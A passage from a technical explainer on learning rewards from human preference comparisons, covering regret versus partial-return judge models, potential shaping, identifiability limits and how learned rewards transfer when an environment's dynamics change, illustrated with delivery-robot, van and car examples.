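The regret model needs two more quantities. V\*(s) is the value of state s under an optimal policy, and Q\*(s, a) is the expected return from taking action a in that state and acting optimally afterwards. The optimal advantage A\*(s, a) is Q\*(s, a) − V\*(s), which is zero for a best action and negative for any other. Knox and colleagues define the regret of a segment as the total advantage its actions gave up:

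$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = \sum_t \big[V^*(s_t) - Q^*(s_t, a_t)\big] = -\sum_t A^*(s_t, a_t)$$

$$P_{\text{regret}}(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\big(\text{regret}(\sigma_2) - \text{regret}(\sigma_1)\big)$$

These formulas leave out discounting, as do the examples below unless they mention it.

If transitions are deterministic, Q\*(s, a) is just the immediate reward plus the value of the next state. The values of the states in the middle of the segment then cancel:

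$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \big[G(\sigma) + V^*(s_{\text{end}})\big]$$

This is the best possible return from the start, minus what the segment earned and the best return still possible from its end.

The two models also make different predictions when transitions involve chance. Buying a lottery ticket is usually a bad decision, even if the ticket wins. The partial-return model predicts that a labeler will prefer a clip of someone winning the lottery to a clip of someone not buying a ticket, while the regret model predicts the reverse.

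If transitions are deterministic and both segments start in the same state, the two models agree when both segments end in terminal states or when both end in the same state. The starting values cancel, and the final values are either zero or cancel too, so only the difference in partial returns is left. For two routes between the same two places, judges who compare regret therefore give the same answers as judges who compare partial returns.

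### Why partial-return labels survive

Suppose the judge follows the partial-return model, and every transition in the two labelled segments corresponds to a target transition with the same reward. Write σ′ for the target segment that corresponds to σ, and r′ for the target reward. Then

$$G(\sigma') = \sum_t r'(s'_t, a'_t, s'_{t+1}) = \sum_t r(s_t, a_t, s_{t+1}) = G(\sigma)$$

This holds for both segments, so the difference between their partial returns is the same in both tasks, and so is the probability that the judge prefers the first. The transition law affects how often a segment occurs, but not the sum of its rewards once it has occurred. The label therefore remains valid under any change of transition law, even by the stricter definition that requires equal probabilities.

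The proof assumes that the target segments are possible, whereas "middle, right, charger" is impossible in the rewired corridor. The proof also concerns only the labels, and even valid labels may not be enough to determine the best target policy.

### A blocked road

A regret label depends on the value of what comes after the segment, which depends on the transition law. Suppose a van is at a junction with two one-way roads. Segment 1 takes the road to x and earns −1. Segment 2 takes a rougher road to y and earns −2. From x, the van can drive straight to the depot, which is terminal, and earn −1, or take a detour and earn −9. From y, the only road to the depot earns −5.

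In the target task, a fallen tree blocks the road straight ahead from x. A van that tries to go straight stays at x and still receives a reward of −1. The best return from x drops from −1 to −9, while the best return from y is unchanged.

| | Segment 1, to x | Segment 2, to y |
|---|---|---|
| Reward in the segment | −1 | −2 |
| Value of the end state, source | −1 | −5 |
| Value of the end state, target | −9 | −5 |
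| Regret, source | 0 | 5 |
| Regret, target | 3 | 0 |

A judge who compares regret prefers segment 1 with probability logistic(5), or about 0.993, in the source task and logistic(−3), or about 0.047, in the target task. A judge who compares partial returns prefers it with probability logistic(1), or about 0.731, in both. The clips look the same in both tasks because neither clip shows the road beyond x, so someone with only the clips and the old label could not tell that the label was now wrong.

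A smaller change would leave the label valid, because segment 1 has less regret as long as x is worth more than −6. If the detour made x worth −5, the probability would fall only to 0.731, because x and y would then be worth the same and only the rewards inside the segments would differ.

Showing the judge complete runs doesn't always prevent the problem. The delivery robot's corridor and kitchen runs both start in the mail room and end in the office, but its wheels can slip, so the transitions are not deterministic. With the task's discount factor of 0.9, a judge who compares regret would choose the corridor run about 86% of the time on the bare floor and 28% of the time on the thick carpet. A judge who adds up the rewards would choose it 88% of the time on both surfaces.

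### Mistaking advantage for reward

Most software fits a reward on the assumption that judges compare partial returns. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023), in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward*, asked what the software learns if the judges compare regret instead.

Both models sum a number over the transitions in each segment and pass the difference between the two sums through the logistic function. The number is the reward in the partial-return model and the optimal advantage in the regret model. Fitting only finds numbers that explain the labels, so with regret labels it produces an approximation of the optimal advantage, which the software then uses as a reward.

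In the source task this does little harm if the advantages are exact. Knox and colleagues prove that when the highest reward available in every state is zero, the optimal policies are exactly those that always choose an action with zero reward. The proof has three steps:

1. No reward is above zero, so no policy can have a positive return, and V\*(s) ≤ 0 in every state.
2. Every state has an action with zero reward, so a policy can collect zero forever, and V\*(s) ≥ 0. Hence V\*(s) = 0 everywhere.
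3. The value of an action is its reward plus the discounted expected value of the next state. That expected value is zero, so Q\*(s, a) = r(s, a), and the best action is the one with the highest immediate reward.

Optimal advantages meet the condition, because the best action in each state has an advantage of zero. Using them as a reward therefore gives the same optimal policies as the true reward.

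The proof holds for any transition probabilities, because every state has value zero and so the expected value of the next state in step 3 is also zero. So if someone trains a new policy on exact advantages from the source task, in a target task with the same states and actions, the optimal policy is still the source policy, even if it doesn't achieve the source task's goal under the new dynamics.

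In the van example, the learned reward is 0 for driving to x and −5 for driving to y. At x, it is 0 for driving straight on and −8 for the detour. In the target task, a van trained on these numbers drives to x and then repeatedly into the fallen tree. Its learned return is zero, the highest possible, while its true return falls by 1 with every attempt. With the true reward, it would have gone through y for a return of −7. This result applies to advantages that depend only on state and action. A reward that also depends on the next state could behave differently.

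Fitting the regret model to regret labels doesn't solve the problem by itself. Knox and colleagues proved in 2022 that unlimited regret labels identify a reward with the right optimal policies, but only for the task in which the judge gave them. If the true reward were replaced by its optimal advantage function, every state would have value zero, by the proof above, so the optimal advantages and the labels would stay the same. Even unlimited regret labels from the source task therefore can't distinguish the two rewards, although they lead to different routes when the road is blocked.

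Restricting the form of a reward can prevent it from representing the advantages. In 2022, Knox and colleagues fitted a reward with only six weights, for features such as coins and roadblocks. Such a reward can give every roadblock the same penalty, but it generally can't give each location its own advantage. They learned rewards from people's labels on one map, then tested them on 100 other maps with the same true reward. The regret model did better than the partial-return model with some amounts of data and about the same with others, and the overall differences were not statistically significant. So regret labels can be useful on a new map, but here the researchers had supplied features that meant the same thing on every map.

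In practice, algorithms learn only approximate advantages, and small errors can greatly change how a policy behaves when those advantages are used as a reward. If the learned advantages around a loop add up to slightly more than zero, an undiscounted policy gains by going round forever. If every loop's total is below zero, the policy will eventually stop. The 2023 paper compared using learned advantages as a reward with choosing the action with the highest advantage, in 1,080 runs on small grid maps. The two methods performed differently in 75 runs. In 73 of those, the sign of the best loop's total, together with whether the truly optimal policy ends the task, predicted which method would do better.

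The fallen tree creates a new loop of this kind. If the learned reward for driving straight on from x is 0.01 too high, the van will keep hitting the tree. If it is 0.01 too low and the other numbers are exact, the total reward for endless attempts is minus infinity, so the van takes the right route, through y, but only by luck.

Advantages are a convenient reward in the source task because the action with the highest immediate reward is the best one. Knox and colleagues found that a standard learning algorithm needed less experience when its reward was the learned advantages rather than the true reward. But advantages identify the best action only because they account for what follows each action in the source task, which may differ from what follows it in the target task.

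The paper also reinterprets how companies fine-tune language models. The usual method learns a score for each response and trains the model to produce high-scoring responses, as if each response were a separate task with no effect on later turns. If the score is a reward, this is hard to justify for a conversation with several turns. If the labels reflect regret, the score is an optimal advantage, and choosing the highest-scoring response is correct. Knox and colleagues mention that one reason to learn a reward instead is that it generalises better to new dynamics. In a conversation, the dynamics include how the user replies, so an advantage learned with one group of users may give the highest score to the wrong response for another.

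### What people compare

Knox and colleagues tested the two models on people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The task was to drive a delivery van around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars, hitting a sheep cost 50, and most moves cost 1 or 2, with small adjustments for coins and roadblocks. The participants learned these amounts, practised driving, and each compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-move segments. The researchers excluded 58 of the 143 participants for poor answers in a comprehension test and 35 more for preferring to hit a sheep. The remaining 50 gave 1,812 preferences.

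The regret model predicted these preferences somewhat better, with an average loss of 0.57, compared with 0.62 for partial return and 0.69 for guessing. A loss of 0.57 corresponds to giving the person's actual answer a probability of about 56%, and a loss of 0.62 to about 54%. The test was hard for both models because the researchers had deliberately included many pairs on which the models disagree.

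They also fitted a more flexible model, with separate weights for the value of the start state, the partial return and the value of the end state. These weights are 0, 1 and 0 in the partial-return model, and −1, 1 and 1 in the regret model. The fitted weights, scaled so that the partial return has a weight of 1, were −0.53, 1 and 0.94. The participants therefore gave the end state nearly as much weight as the regret model does, but the start state only about half as much.

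The end-state weight matters most for reusing labels because it determines how much a change beyond the end of the clip can affect the answer. With the unscaled weights from the study, a judge would prefer segment 1 in the van example about 83% of the time with the road open and 28% with it blocked. These numbers are only illustrative, because the weights come from a different task, but they suggest that people's labels can reverse as pure regret labels do.

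The study can't show whether people judge decisions or expected outcomes, because in its deterministic task the regret of a segment equals the expected return it lost. In a task with chance, someone could judge a clip by how well off the buyer of the lottery ticket is at the end and ignore whether buying it was wise. The regret model also assumes that people recognise optimal behaviour when they see it. Knox and colleagues expect this to be less true in areas where the judge has little expertise.

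### Asking for a different comparison

If partial-return labels are easier to reuse, one could try to get judges to give them. In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried several ways of steering people towards a chosen preference model and compared each steered group with a control group on similar delivery tasks.

| Method | Steering towards partial return | Steering towards regret |
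|---|---|---|
| Show the quantity next to each clip | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Train people to calculate it | Significant shift | Significant shift |
| Train them on one task, then collect labels on another | Significant shift | No clear shift |
| Change only the question | Small but significant shift | No significant shift |

Showing the quantity requires knowing the true reward, so it is mainly a proof of concept. Changing the question requires nothing extra. The control group was asked "Which path do you prefer?", the group steered towards partial return was asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?", and the group steered towards regret was asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?" The first experiment had about 40 people per group, but the others had only nine or ten.

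The third method is the closest to what a company might do, which is to train its judges once and then employ them on many tasks. Training people to compare partial returns carried over to a new task with different rewards. But the untrained group's labels still fitted the regret model better than the trained group's labels fitted the partial-return model. The regret training did not carry over. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect this is because calculating regret is tiring, and the participants' own reports support this explanation.

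Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the task with tunnels that led to random places, the question "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to make people compare expected outcomes, including luck, but it significantly shifted their answers towards regret. Anyone who reuses an old dataset should therefore find out what question the judges answered, but they can't tell from the question alone which model the judges followed.

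### Judges who predict the future differently

The regret model assumes that the judge knows how an optimal policy would continue. Assmus, Zhang and Ying (2026), in *SP3O*, consider this unrealistic in complicated tasks and propose an intermediate model. Their judge adds the reward in the segment to an estimate of what the policy on the screen would go on to earn:

$$P(\sigma_1 \succ \sigma_2) = \text{logistic}\Big(\big[R(\sigma_1) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q}(\sigma_1)\big] - \big[R(\sigma_2) + \gamma^{L-1}\hat{Q}(\sigma_2)\big]\Big)$$

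Here L is the number of steps in the segment, γ is the discount factor, R is the discounted reward before the last step, and Q̂ is the judge's imperfect estimate of the return from the last step onwards. The judge needs to understand only how the current policy behaves, and can partly learn this from the clips.

Under this model, a label can become invalid even if the task stays the same. Suppose the van's current policy always takes the detour from x, although the road ahead is open. A judge who expects this prefers segment 2, because the undiscounted totals are −10 for segment 1 and −7 for segment 2. Once the policy learns to drive straight on, the totals are −2 and −7, and the same judge prefers segment 1.

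Longer segments reduce the weight of the predicted future. With a discount factor of 0.99, the weight is 0.96 for a 5-step segment and 0.61 for a 50-step segment. The robot experiments by Assmus and colleagues don't test whether people judge this way, because a program computed the preferences from the true rewards and the rest of each recorded run.

A judge may also be wrong about the dynamics. A judge who compares regret and hasn't been told about the fallen tree will still prefer segment 1 with probability 0.993 in the target task. The old label is still valid, but it favours a road that now leads to a return of −10 instead of −7. A judge who hears a false report of a fallen tree in the source task will change the label there, although neither the task nor the judge's goals have changed. For judges who look ahead, premise 4 must therefore be about the transition law they believe in, which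 may not be the real one.

*Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (Marklund and Van Roy, 2024) models a judge's choices with the bootstrapped return, which takes into account the judge's beliefs about future rewards. It shows that an agent can infer the judge's goals from these choices, whatever the judge believes. This is encouraging for transfer, because the goals can stay the same even if the labels change.

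When two segments start in the same state and end in the same state, the judge's beliefs about what happens after that end state add the same amount to both segments and cancel out. The judge's answer then depends only on the rewards inside the segments, so the label stays valid if what happens afterwards changes, provided the rewards still agree. Such pairs would be especially useful for reusing labels, but they are not always available. Assmus and colleagues point out that some environments don't even allow two segments to start from the same state.

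## What comparisons reveal about the reward

If a judge compares segments by their total reward, the labels stay valid when the transition law changes. But a robot in a new building also needs a reward to train on, and several rewards can fit the same labels. Skalse and colleagues prove which rewards still fit after unlimited comparisons by a judge who follows the model exactly. The set of rewards that fit depends on which segments the judge compares and whether the judge makes mistakes.

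In the theorems, a transition is possible if its probability under the transition law is above zero, and reachable if it can also occur in a run from a starting state.

### Noisy comparisons of segments

The most informative labels come from a judge who compares all possible segments, of any length, and makes mistakes at the rates the Bradley–Terry model predicts. These labels determine the exact reward of every possible transition, leaving only the rewards of impossible transitions undetermined.

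The proof compares a single transition with an empty segment, which has a return of zero. If the transition's reward is r and the judge prefers it to the empty segment with probability P, then

$$P = \frac{e^{\beta r}}{e^{\beta r} + 1} \quad\Rightarrow\quad r = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{P}{1-P}$$

The noise level is set by β, and a judge with a higher β makes fewer mistakes. The formulas so far have used β = 1. Entering the kitchen earns the delivery robot −3, counting the attempt, so this judge would prefer entering the kitchen to nothing about 4.7% of the time. Applying the formula to this percentage gives −3 again.

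Comparing segments of unequal length gives the same information as comparing a segment with an empty clip, which judges are never shown. Suppose the robot tries to leave the mail room and its wheels slip. A segment with one such attempt has a partial return of −1, and a segment with two has −2, so the judge prefers the shorter one 73% of the time. Subtracting the shorter segment's return from the longer one's gives the reward of one attempt. Comparing that attempt with other transitions then gives their rewards.

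This result is good news for transfer. Suppose every transition that is possible in the target task was also possible in the source task, and the true reward is the same function of state, action and next state in both. The learned reward r̂ then equals the true reward r on everything the robot can do in the target. For every policy π and every such transition law P′,

$$J(\pi;\, \hat r, P') = J(\pi;\, r, P')$$

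The best policy under the learned reward is therefore also the best under the true one, even if the discount factor changes. The thick carpet meets the condition because it creates no new transition. The new lobby and the rewired corridor do not. In the corridor, the transition "middle, right, other end" was impossible before. Skalse and colleagues warn that many other kinds of data determine only the average reward over next states, but here the judge sees which next state occurred.

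### Comparisons of whole runs

Suppose the judge compares only complete runs from a starting state, with the same kind of noise. Comparing each run with one reference run gives the return of every run, except for a constant that they all share. Skalse and colleagues prove that the rewards that fit can differ in two ways. They can disagree about unreachable transitions, and they can differ by potential shaping:

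$$r'(s, a, s') = r(s, a, s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

Here γ is the discount factor, and the potential Φ assigns a number to each state. Φ must be zero in terminal states and have the same value in all starting states.

A shaped reward can look very wrong. If the kitchen has a potential of 10, every other room has a potential of 0, and the discount factor is 0.9, entering the kitchen earns −3 + 9 = 6 instead of −3, and going on to the office earns 9 − 10 = −1 instead of 9. But the kitchen run still has a return of 6 + 0.9 × (−1) = 5.1, the same as before, so no comparison of whole runs can reveal the change.

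It also does no harm, as Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) proved in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*. Jenner, van Hoof and Gleave (2022), in *Calculus on MDPs*, give a short version of the argument. Over the first T steps of a run, shaping adds

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} \gamma^t\big[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\big] = \gamma^T\,\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

1. The run gains the potential of each intermediate state on arrival and loses it on departure, with the same discount, so these terms cancel.
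2. The term for the last state is zero if the run ends in a terminal state. In an endless run it shrinks towards zero, because γ is below 1 and the potential is bounded.
3. Only −Φ(s₀) remains. The policy doesn't choose the starting state, so every policy's expected return changes by the same amount.

The transition law affects which runs occur, but the argument doesn't use it, so shaping preserves the best policies under any transition law and any distribution of starting states. Klassen (2016), in slides on the 1999 paper, adds that shaping preserves nearly optimal policies too, since each policy falls short of the best by the same amount as before. Without discounting, the proof also requires every run to end.

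The formula must use the state that the robot actually reaches. Knox and colleagues note that if the potential is the optimal value function, the shaped reward becomes the optimal advantage. In the van example, driving straight on from x had an advantage of 0, and a van trained on that number kept hitting the fallen tree. If the shaped reward is defined on whole transitions, it is still 0 for reaching the depot, but −1 for trying to drive on and staying at x. The van then compares −8 for going through x with −5 for going through y, and correctly chooses y. The shaping itself causes no error, but source labels could not have supplied that −1, since no van ever stayed at x in the source task.

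Other bonuses can change the best policy. In an example from Klassen, a bicycle loses 1 for each move and gains a bonus of 3 for each move towards the goal. Going forwards and back earns 2 − 1 = 1, so the bicycle does better by going back and forth than by reaching the goal. If the bonus comes from a potential, the move back also loses the 3 gained by going forwards, and the round trip totals −2. Klassen quotes researchers who made this mistake in 1998. Their agent drove in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius around its starting point.

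Ng and colleagues also proved the converse, that any other added term changes the best policy for some reward and some transition law. Jenner and colleagues extended this to cases where we already know some transitions are impossible, as long as different actions could lead to the different next states. So if whole-run labels left any other added term undetermined on reachable transitions, that term could change the best policy under some change of dynamics.

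Shaping is harmless only if the discount factor stays the same. Suppose the target task has a discount factor of 0.5 and the robot uses the shaped reward from above. Without slips, the kitchen run is worth 6 − 0.5 = 5.5 and the corridor run is worth 3.5, so the robot goes through the kitchen. Under the true reward, the kitchen run is worth only 1.5.

The same mismatch can occur without any transfer. Skalse and colleagues assume that the judge discounts rewards as the task does, but the standard fitting formula adds them up without discounting. Labels comparing whole runs then can't rule out shaping with a discount factor of 1. If the algorithm trains the policy with a discount factor of 0.9, a kitchen potential of more than 20 would send the robot the wrong way, even in the original building.

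### Judges who never make mistakes

If a judge always picks the segment with the higher return, the labels show only the order of the returns. Labels from a judge who sometimes errs contain more information, because under the Bradley–Terry model the frequency of mistakes also shows how large the gap between the returns is.

| What the judge compares | Does the judge err? | What stays open |
|---|---|---|
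| All possible segments | Yes | Rewards of impossible transitions |
| Whole runs | Yes | Potential shaping; rewards of unreachable transitions |
| All possible segments | No | At least the scale of the reward and impossible transitions, and in some tasks much more |
| Whole runs | No | At least potential shaping, scale and unreachable transitions |
| Lotteries over whole runs | No | Potential shaping, scale and unreachable transitions |

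Scale means multiplying every reward by the same positive number, which never changes the best policy.

The order of segments reveals more about the reward in some tasks than in others. Skalse and colleagues describe a task with one state and two actions, whose rewards are 1 and 1 + γ. Taking the first action twice earns exactly as much as taking the second once, so a tie between these segments determines the ratio of the two rewards. In another of their tasks, the agent earns something on its first move and nothing afterwards, so the order shows only that the first reward is positive. In every task, the order determines at least which possible transitions earn more than others and which earn zero. For whole runs, the theorem gives only a lower limit on the ambiguity, and the exact ambiguity is still an open question.

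This matters when the target task involves chance. Suppose a parcel can arrive in the morning (A), arrive in the afternoon (B) or get lost (C). In the source task, each action has a guaranteed outcome, so the judge's ranking of A over B over C is enough to choose the best action. In the target task, the robot must choose between a safe route that always leads to B and a shortcut that leads to A with probability 0.7 and otherwise to C.

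Suppose A is worth 1 and C is worth 0, so the shortcut is worth 0.7. If B is worth 0.5, the robot should take the shortcut, but if B is worth 0.9, it should take the safe route. The judge's ranking is the same in both cases, and all three outcomes already occurred in the source task, so more labels of this kind would not help the robot choose.

The noisy judge's choices would reveal how much B is worth. With β = 1, this judge prefers A to B 62% of the time if B is worth 0.5, and 52% of the time if B is worth 0.9. If only the ranking is available, the worst-case approach of Lazzati and Metelli still limits the expected loss to at most 0.21 for any value of B between 0 and 1, by taking the shortcut with probability 0.7.

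One could also ask the infallible judge to choose between lotteries, such as B for certain or a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of C. The answer shows directly which route to take, and varying the percentages until the judge is indifferent gives the value of B. The theorem on lotteries is a version of von Neumann and Morgenstern's result that such choices determine a person's utilities except for their scale and zero point.

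A similar problem arises with language models. Whitfill and Slocum (2025) prove in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* that no algorithm given only which response is better can always choose the best model. One model might correct a dangerous medical error on one prompt, while another improves the style on two. An algorithm that counts wins would choose the second model, although the first model's improvement matters far more.

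As a remedy, five labelers were asked how much they would pay to get the better response instead of the worse one, and they gave over 25,000 answers. They reported that this took only about 6–10% longer than choosing a response. A model trained on the amounts predicted new amounts with a squared error 56% smaller than a model trained on choices alone. Some of this gain is unsurprising, since the model trained on choices had never seen amounts of money during training.

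### A constant added to every step

Many experiments use segments of equal length, and Knox and colleagues assume this in their definition of a preference dataset. If both segments have L steps, adding a constant c to the reward at every step adds Lc to both partial returns. The difference between the returns stays the same, so we cannot infer c from the labels, no matter how many there are or how noisy they are.

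Suppose every episode in the source building lasts 50 steps, and after a delivery the robot waits in the office without penalty. If the learned reward is 3 too high at every step, including the waiting steps, every policy's return rises by the same amount. The robot therefore behaves well, and nothing in the source task indicates the error.

In the target building, the episode ends when the robot delivers the parcel. Without slips, the corridor run is worth 2 + 0.9 × 12 = 12.8 under the learned reward. Moving back and forth between the mail room and the corridor earns 2 per step, for a total of 20 if it continues forever, so the robot never delivers the parcel. Under the true reward, delivering it is worth 7.1 and moving back and forth is worth −10.

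A negative constant has the opposite effect. Suppose the target building also has a staircase by the mail room, and falling down it gives a reward of −5 and ends the episode. If the learned reward is 20 too low at every step, falling is worth −25 and delivering the parcel −30.9, so the robot chooses to fall.

Potential shaping explains why the constant is harmless in one task and harmful in another. In a task that never ends, adding c to the reward at every step is the same as shaping with a potential of −c / (1 − γ) in every state. But terminal states must have a potential of zero, so if episodes can end, adding the constant is no longer potential shaping.

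Skalse and colleagues' theorem on segments avoids this problem by allowing segments of every length. They leave open what happens when segments have a minimum or maximum length. Even a few reliable comparisons between segments of different lengths would help determine the constant. Software could also extend a finished run with empty steps whose reward is fixed at zero. A two-move delivery followed by an empty step then has the same length as a three-move run but contains one fewer real move.

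### Relaxing the assumptions

The theorems assume unlimited data, so that we know exactly how often the judge prefers each segment. Whitfill and Slocum say that real datasets usually contain only one comparison of each pair. Learning is still possible if different pairs depend on the same unknown quantities. According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026), if the reward is a weighted sum of p known features and the judge also gives the strength of each preference, about p + 1 well-chosen comparisons can suffice in principle. The delivery robot's reward has three features: moves, kitchen entries and deliveries. But the paper says that we generally don't know whether the reward has this form or which comparisons to choose, so real datasets need many more comparisons.

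The choice of pairs also limits what even unlimited data can reveal about the reward. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) notes that comparing responses to the same prompt determines the reward only up to an offset for each prompt. The offset doesn't matter if the model answers only one prompt, because the model doesn't choose that prompt. But in a longer conversation, the model's answer influences what the user writes next, so a wrong offset could lead the model to steer users towards prompts with high scores.

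The exact form of the noise is harder to justify. Whitfill and Slocum compare fixing an obvious spelling error in a response with fixing dangerous medical advice. People would choose the corrected response nearly every time in both cases, so the Bradley–Terry model gives the two improvements about the same value. How often people choose a response may depend on how easy the difference is to see rather than how much it matters.

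Even if we don't know the form of the noise, we can still tell from the labels which gaps are larger, as long as larger gaps always produce fewer mistakes. If a judge confuses A with B more often than B with C, then B is worth more than 0.5. The choice of route depends on whether B is worth more than 0.7, which these comparisons don't settle, although comparisons with further outcomes could narrow the range.

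In *Sign-SZPO*, Zhang and Ying (2025) avoid the problem by not fitting a reward. Their algorithm makes a small random change to the policy, and the judge compares batches of runs from the old and new policies. The majority vote determines whether the algorithm moves the policy in the direction of the change or away from it. They prove that this works for a broad class of unknown noise models, within a limit set by the batch size.

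The parcel example shows why batch size matters. Suppose B is worth 0.9 and the judge hardly ever errs. With one run per batch, the shortcut wins about 70% of the votes because A beats B, even though the safe route is better on average. With ten runs per batch, the shortcut's average exceeds 0.9 only if all ten runs lead to A, which happens about 3% of the time. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be good at averaging large batches. Their method also needs new labels on runs from the target task, so it offers no way to reuse old ones.

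An unknown noise level is less of a problem if it is the same for every pair. Only the product of β and the reward affects the labels, so we can still learn the reward up to scale. *Trust, Don't Trust, or Flip* (2026) extends this to several judges of unknown reliability. If a chain of comparisons connects all the trajectories, and the judges have enough comparisons in common, the labels determine the returns up to one scale and one constant. If some judges may answer backwards, the scale could be negative, because flipping the sign of every reward and every judge's reliability gives the same labels. We then need a reason to trust at least one judge to know which sign is right.

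The noise may also vary between responses. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) gives each response an average reward and its own amount of noise, and shows that comparisons alone cannot determine both uniquely. The paper adds two questions, each about whether a single response exceeds a different fixed standard. For example, if judges place a response above a standard of 0 about 84% of the time and above a standard of 1 half the time, its average reward and standard deviation must both be 1. Such questions would also reveal a constant added to the reward at every step, which comparisons of equal-length segments do not detect.

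*Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) allows many more rewards to fit the same comparisons. In its model, the judge may attend more closely to some pairs than to others, and may have a default answer unrelated to the reward. Suppose the judge prefers the corridor run 88% of the time. The corridor run's reward could be higher by 2 with normal attention, or by 0.5 with four times the attention. The kitchen run's reward could even be higher by 1, if the judge's default is the corridor and is strong enough.

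With no restriction on these defaults, any reward fits any set of comparison probabilities, so more data or a larger network doesn't help. If there are no defaults but attention can vary freely, the labels reveal only the order, and the parcel problem returns. Real judges are probably not this erratic, and showing the two clips in random order at least removes the bias toward whichever comes first. But the size of a learned reward still depends partly on assumptions about the judge that cannot be tested with the labels.

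Finally, the judge has to compare partial returns. If the judge compares regret, the same calculations recover advantages instead of rewards. Even when all judges compare partial returns, if their rewards differ, their combined labels can give a different ranking from their average reward. Suppose 30% of judges value X above Y by 4, and the other 70% value Y above X by 1. On average X is worth 0.5 more, but the combined labels favour Y 52% of the time. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2025) proves that no method can reliably recover the ranking by average reward from such labels without information about the judges. Anyone who plans to reuse a dataset should therefore record which judge gave each label.

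## What the reward function may depend on

Comparisons of segments can reveal the reward of each transition, but a fitted reward function can represent how reward depends on the next state only if it takes the next state as an input. Christiano and colleagues' network takes only a state and an action, so if a robot tries to drive through a door, the network assigns the same reward whether the robot gets through or its wheels slip. This may do no harm in the source task, but under different dynamics it can make the worse action look better.

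Researchers write rewards in three ways. A state-only reward r(s) depends on the agent's current state, a state-action reward r(s, a) also depends on the action it takes, and a transition reward r(s, a, s′) also depends on the next state.

### Driving fast or slowly

Suppose a car can drive fast or slowly, and each drive is a separate one-step episode. A fast drive earns a reward of 2 and a slow one earns 1. A crash, which can only happen on a fast drive, subtracts 10. On the dry roads of the source task, a fast drive crashes with probability 0.01, so its average reward is 2 − 0.01 × 10 = 1.9. On the icy roads of the target task, the probability is 0.3 and the average is 2 − 0.3 × 10 = −1.

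A transition reward has separate entries for a fast drive that ends safely (2) and one that ends in a crash (−8). Weighted by the target's probabilities, they average −1, so a policy trained on this reward in the target drives slowly. A state-action reward has only one entry for driving fast. If that entry is the source average of 1.9, a policy trained on it in the target drives fast and averages −1 per drive, whereas driving slowly would give 1. The same state-action reward would produce the right policy if the target's crash probability were below 0.1.

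Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, note that in a fixed task nothing is lost by leaving out the next state, because one can replace the transition rewards with their average:

$$r(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\; r(s,a,s')$$

P in this formula is the source task's transition law, so the state-action reward depends on the source task's dynamics. Nobody can tell from a reward of 1.9 alone how much of it is due to crashes.

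A network fitted to preference labels doesn't learn exactly this average. Suppose a judge who adds up rewards compares a fast drive with a slow one, and prefers the fast drive 73% of the time if it ended safely and almost never if it ended in a crash. In the source task, fast drives then win about 72% of the comparisons, so a state-action network scores them 0.96 higher than slow drives, instead of the average difference of 0.9. Fresh labels from the icy roads would not fix the problem, because fast drives would still win 51% of the comparisons there. The network would still score them slightly higher, although slow drives earn 2 more on average. Giving the network the next state as an input fixes the problem, as long as the labelled clips include some crashes.

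### Redistribution over next states

A reward function with the right inputs can still have the wrong values if the data determines only their averages. The three reward functions below assign the same values to slow drives and have the same average for fast drives in the source task.

| Reward | Fast, safe | Fast, crash | Source average | Target average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 2 | −8 | 1.9 | −1 |
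| Crash makes no difference | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 | 1.9 |
| Crash earns a bonus | 1.8 | 11.8 | 1.9 | 4.8 |

Skalse and colleagues call a change from one of these rewards to another an S′-redistribution, where S′ stands for the next state. It moves reward between the possible next states but keeps the average for every state and action under the source law P₁:

$$\mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_1(s,a)}\big[r_1(s,a,s')\big] = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim P_1(s,a)}\big[r_2(s,a,s')\big]$$

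They prove that if the source data can't reveal redistribution, it puts no limits on the target's average rewards for states and actions whose next-state probabilities differ between the two tasks. For any choice of numbers L(s, a), some reward function fits the source data as well as the true one does and averages exactly L(s, a) in the target for every such state and action.

For the car, the proof amounts to solving two equations. Write x for the reward of a safe fast drive and y for that of a crash:

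$$0.99x + 0.01y = 1.9, \qquad 0.7x + 0.3y = L$$

Each pair of probabilities adds up to 1 and the pairs differ, so neither pair is a multiple of the other, and the equations have a solution for every L. Setting L to −1 gives the true reward. Setting it to 100 gives about −1.5 for a safe drive and 337 for a crash. If an action can lead to more than two states, there are more unknowns but still only two equations.

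*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* later generalizes this result. If the laws differ in even one state, data that can't detect redistribution no longer guarantees an optimal policy in the target. The paper also measures how differently two rewards rank policies, from 0 for the same ranking to 1 for opposite rewards. However small the change in the law, there are always two rewards that fit the data but score 1 against each other under the new law.

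The paper illustrates this with a slippery grid, where a robot that tries to go right ends up to the right, above right or below right with equal probability. One reward function might give 1 for each of these three moves. Another might give −1 for the straight move and 2 for each diagonal one, which also averages 1. If both give the opposite values for moves to the left and 0 for straight moves up or down, they are equivalent on this grid. On a grid that isn't slippery, the robot does best by going right under the first reward function and left under the second.

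These are worst cases, and some require absurdly large differences in reward. The target average for fast driving is 1.9 + (p − 0.01)(y − x), where p is the target's crash probability. Bringing that average down to −1 takes a gap of 10 between a safe drive and a crash when p = 0.3, but a gap of 2,900 when p = 0.011. Limiting the size of the rewards in advance therefore also limits the damage from a small change in the law, but the theorems assume no such limit.

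### Which labels can detect a redistribution

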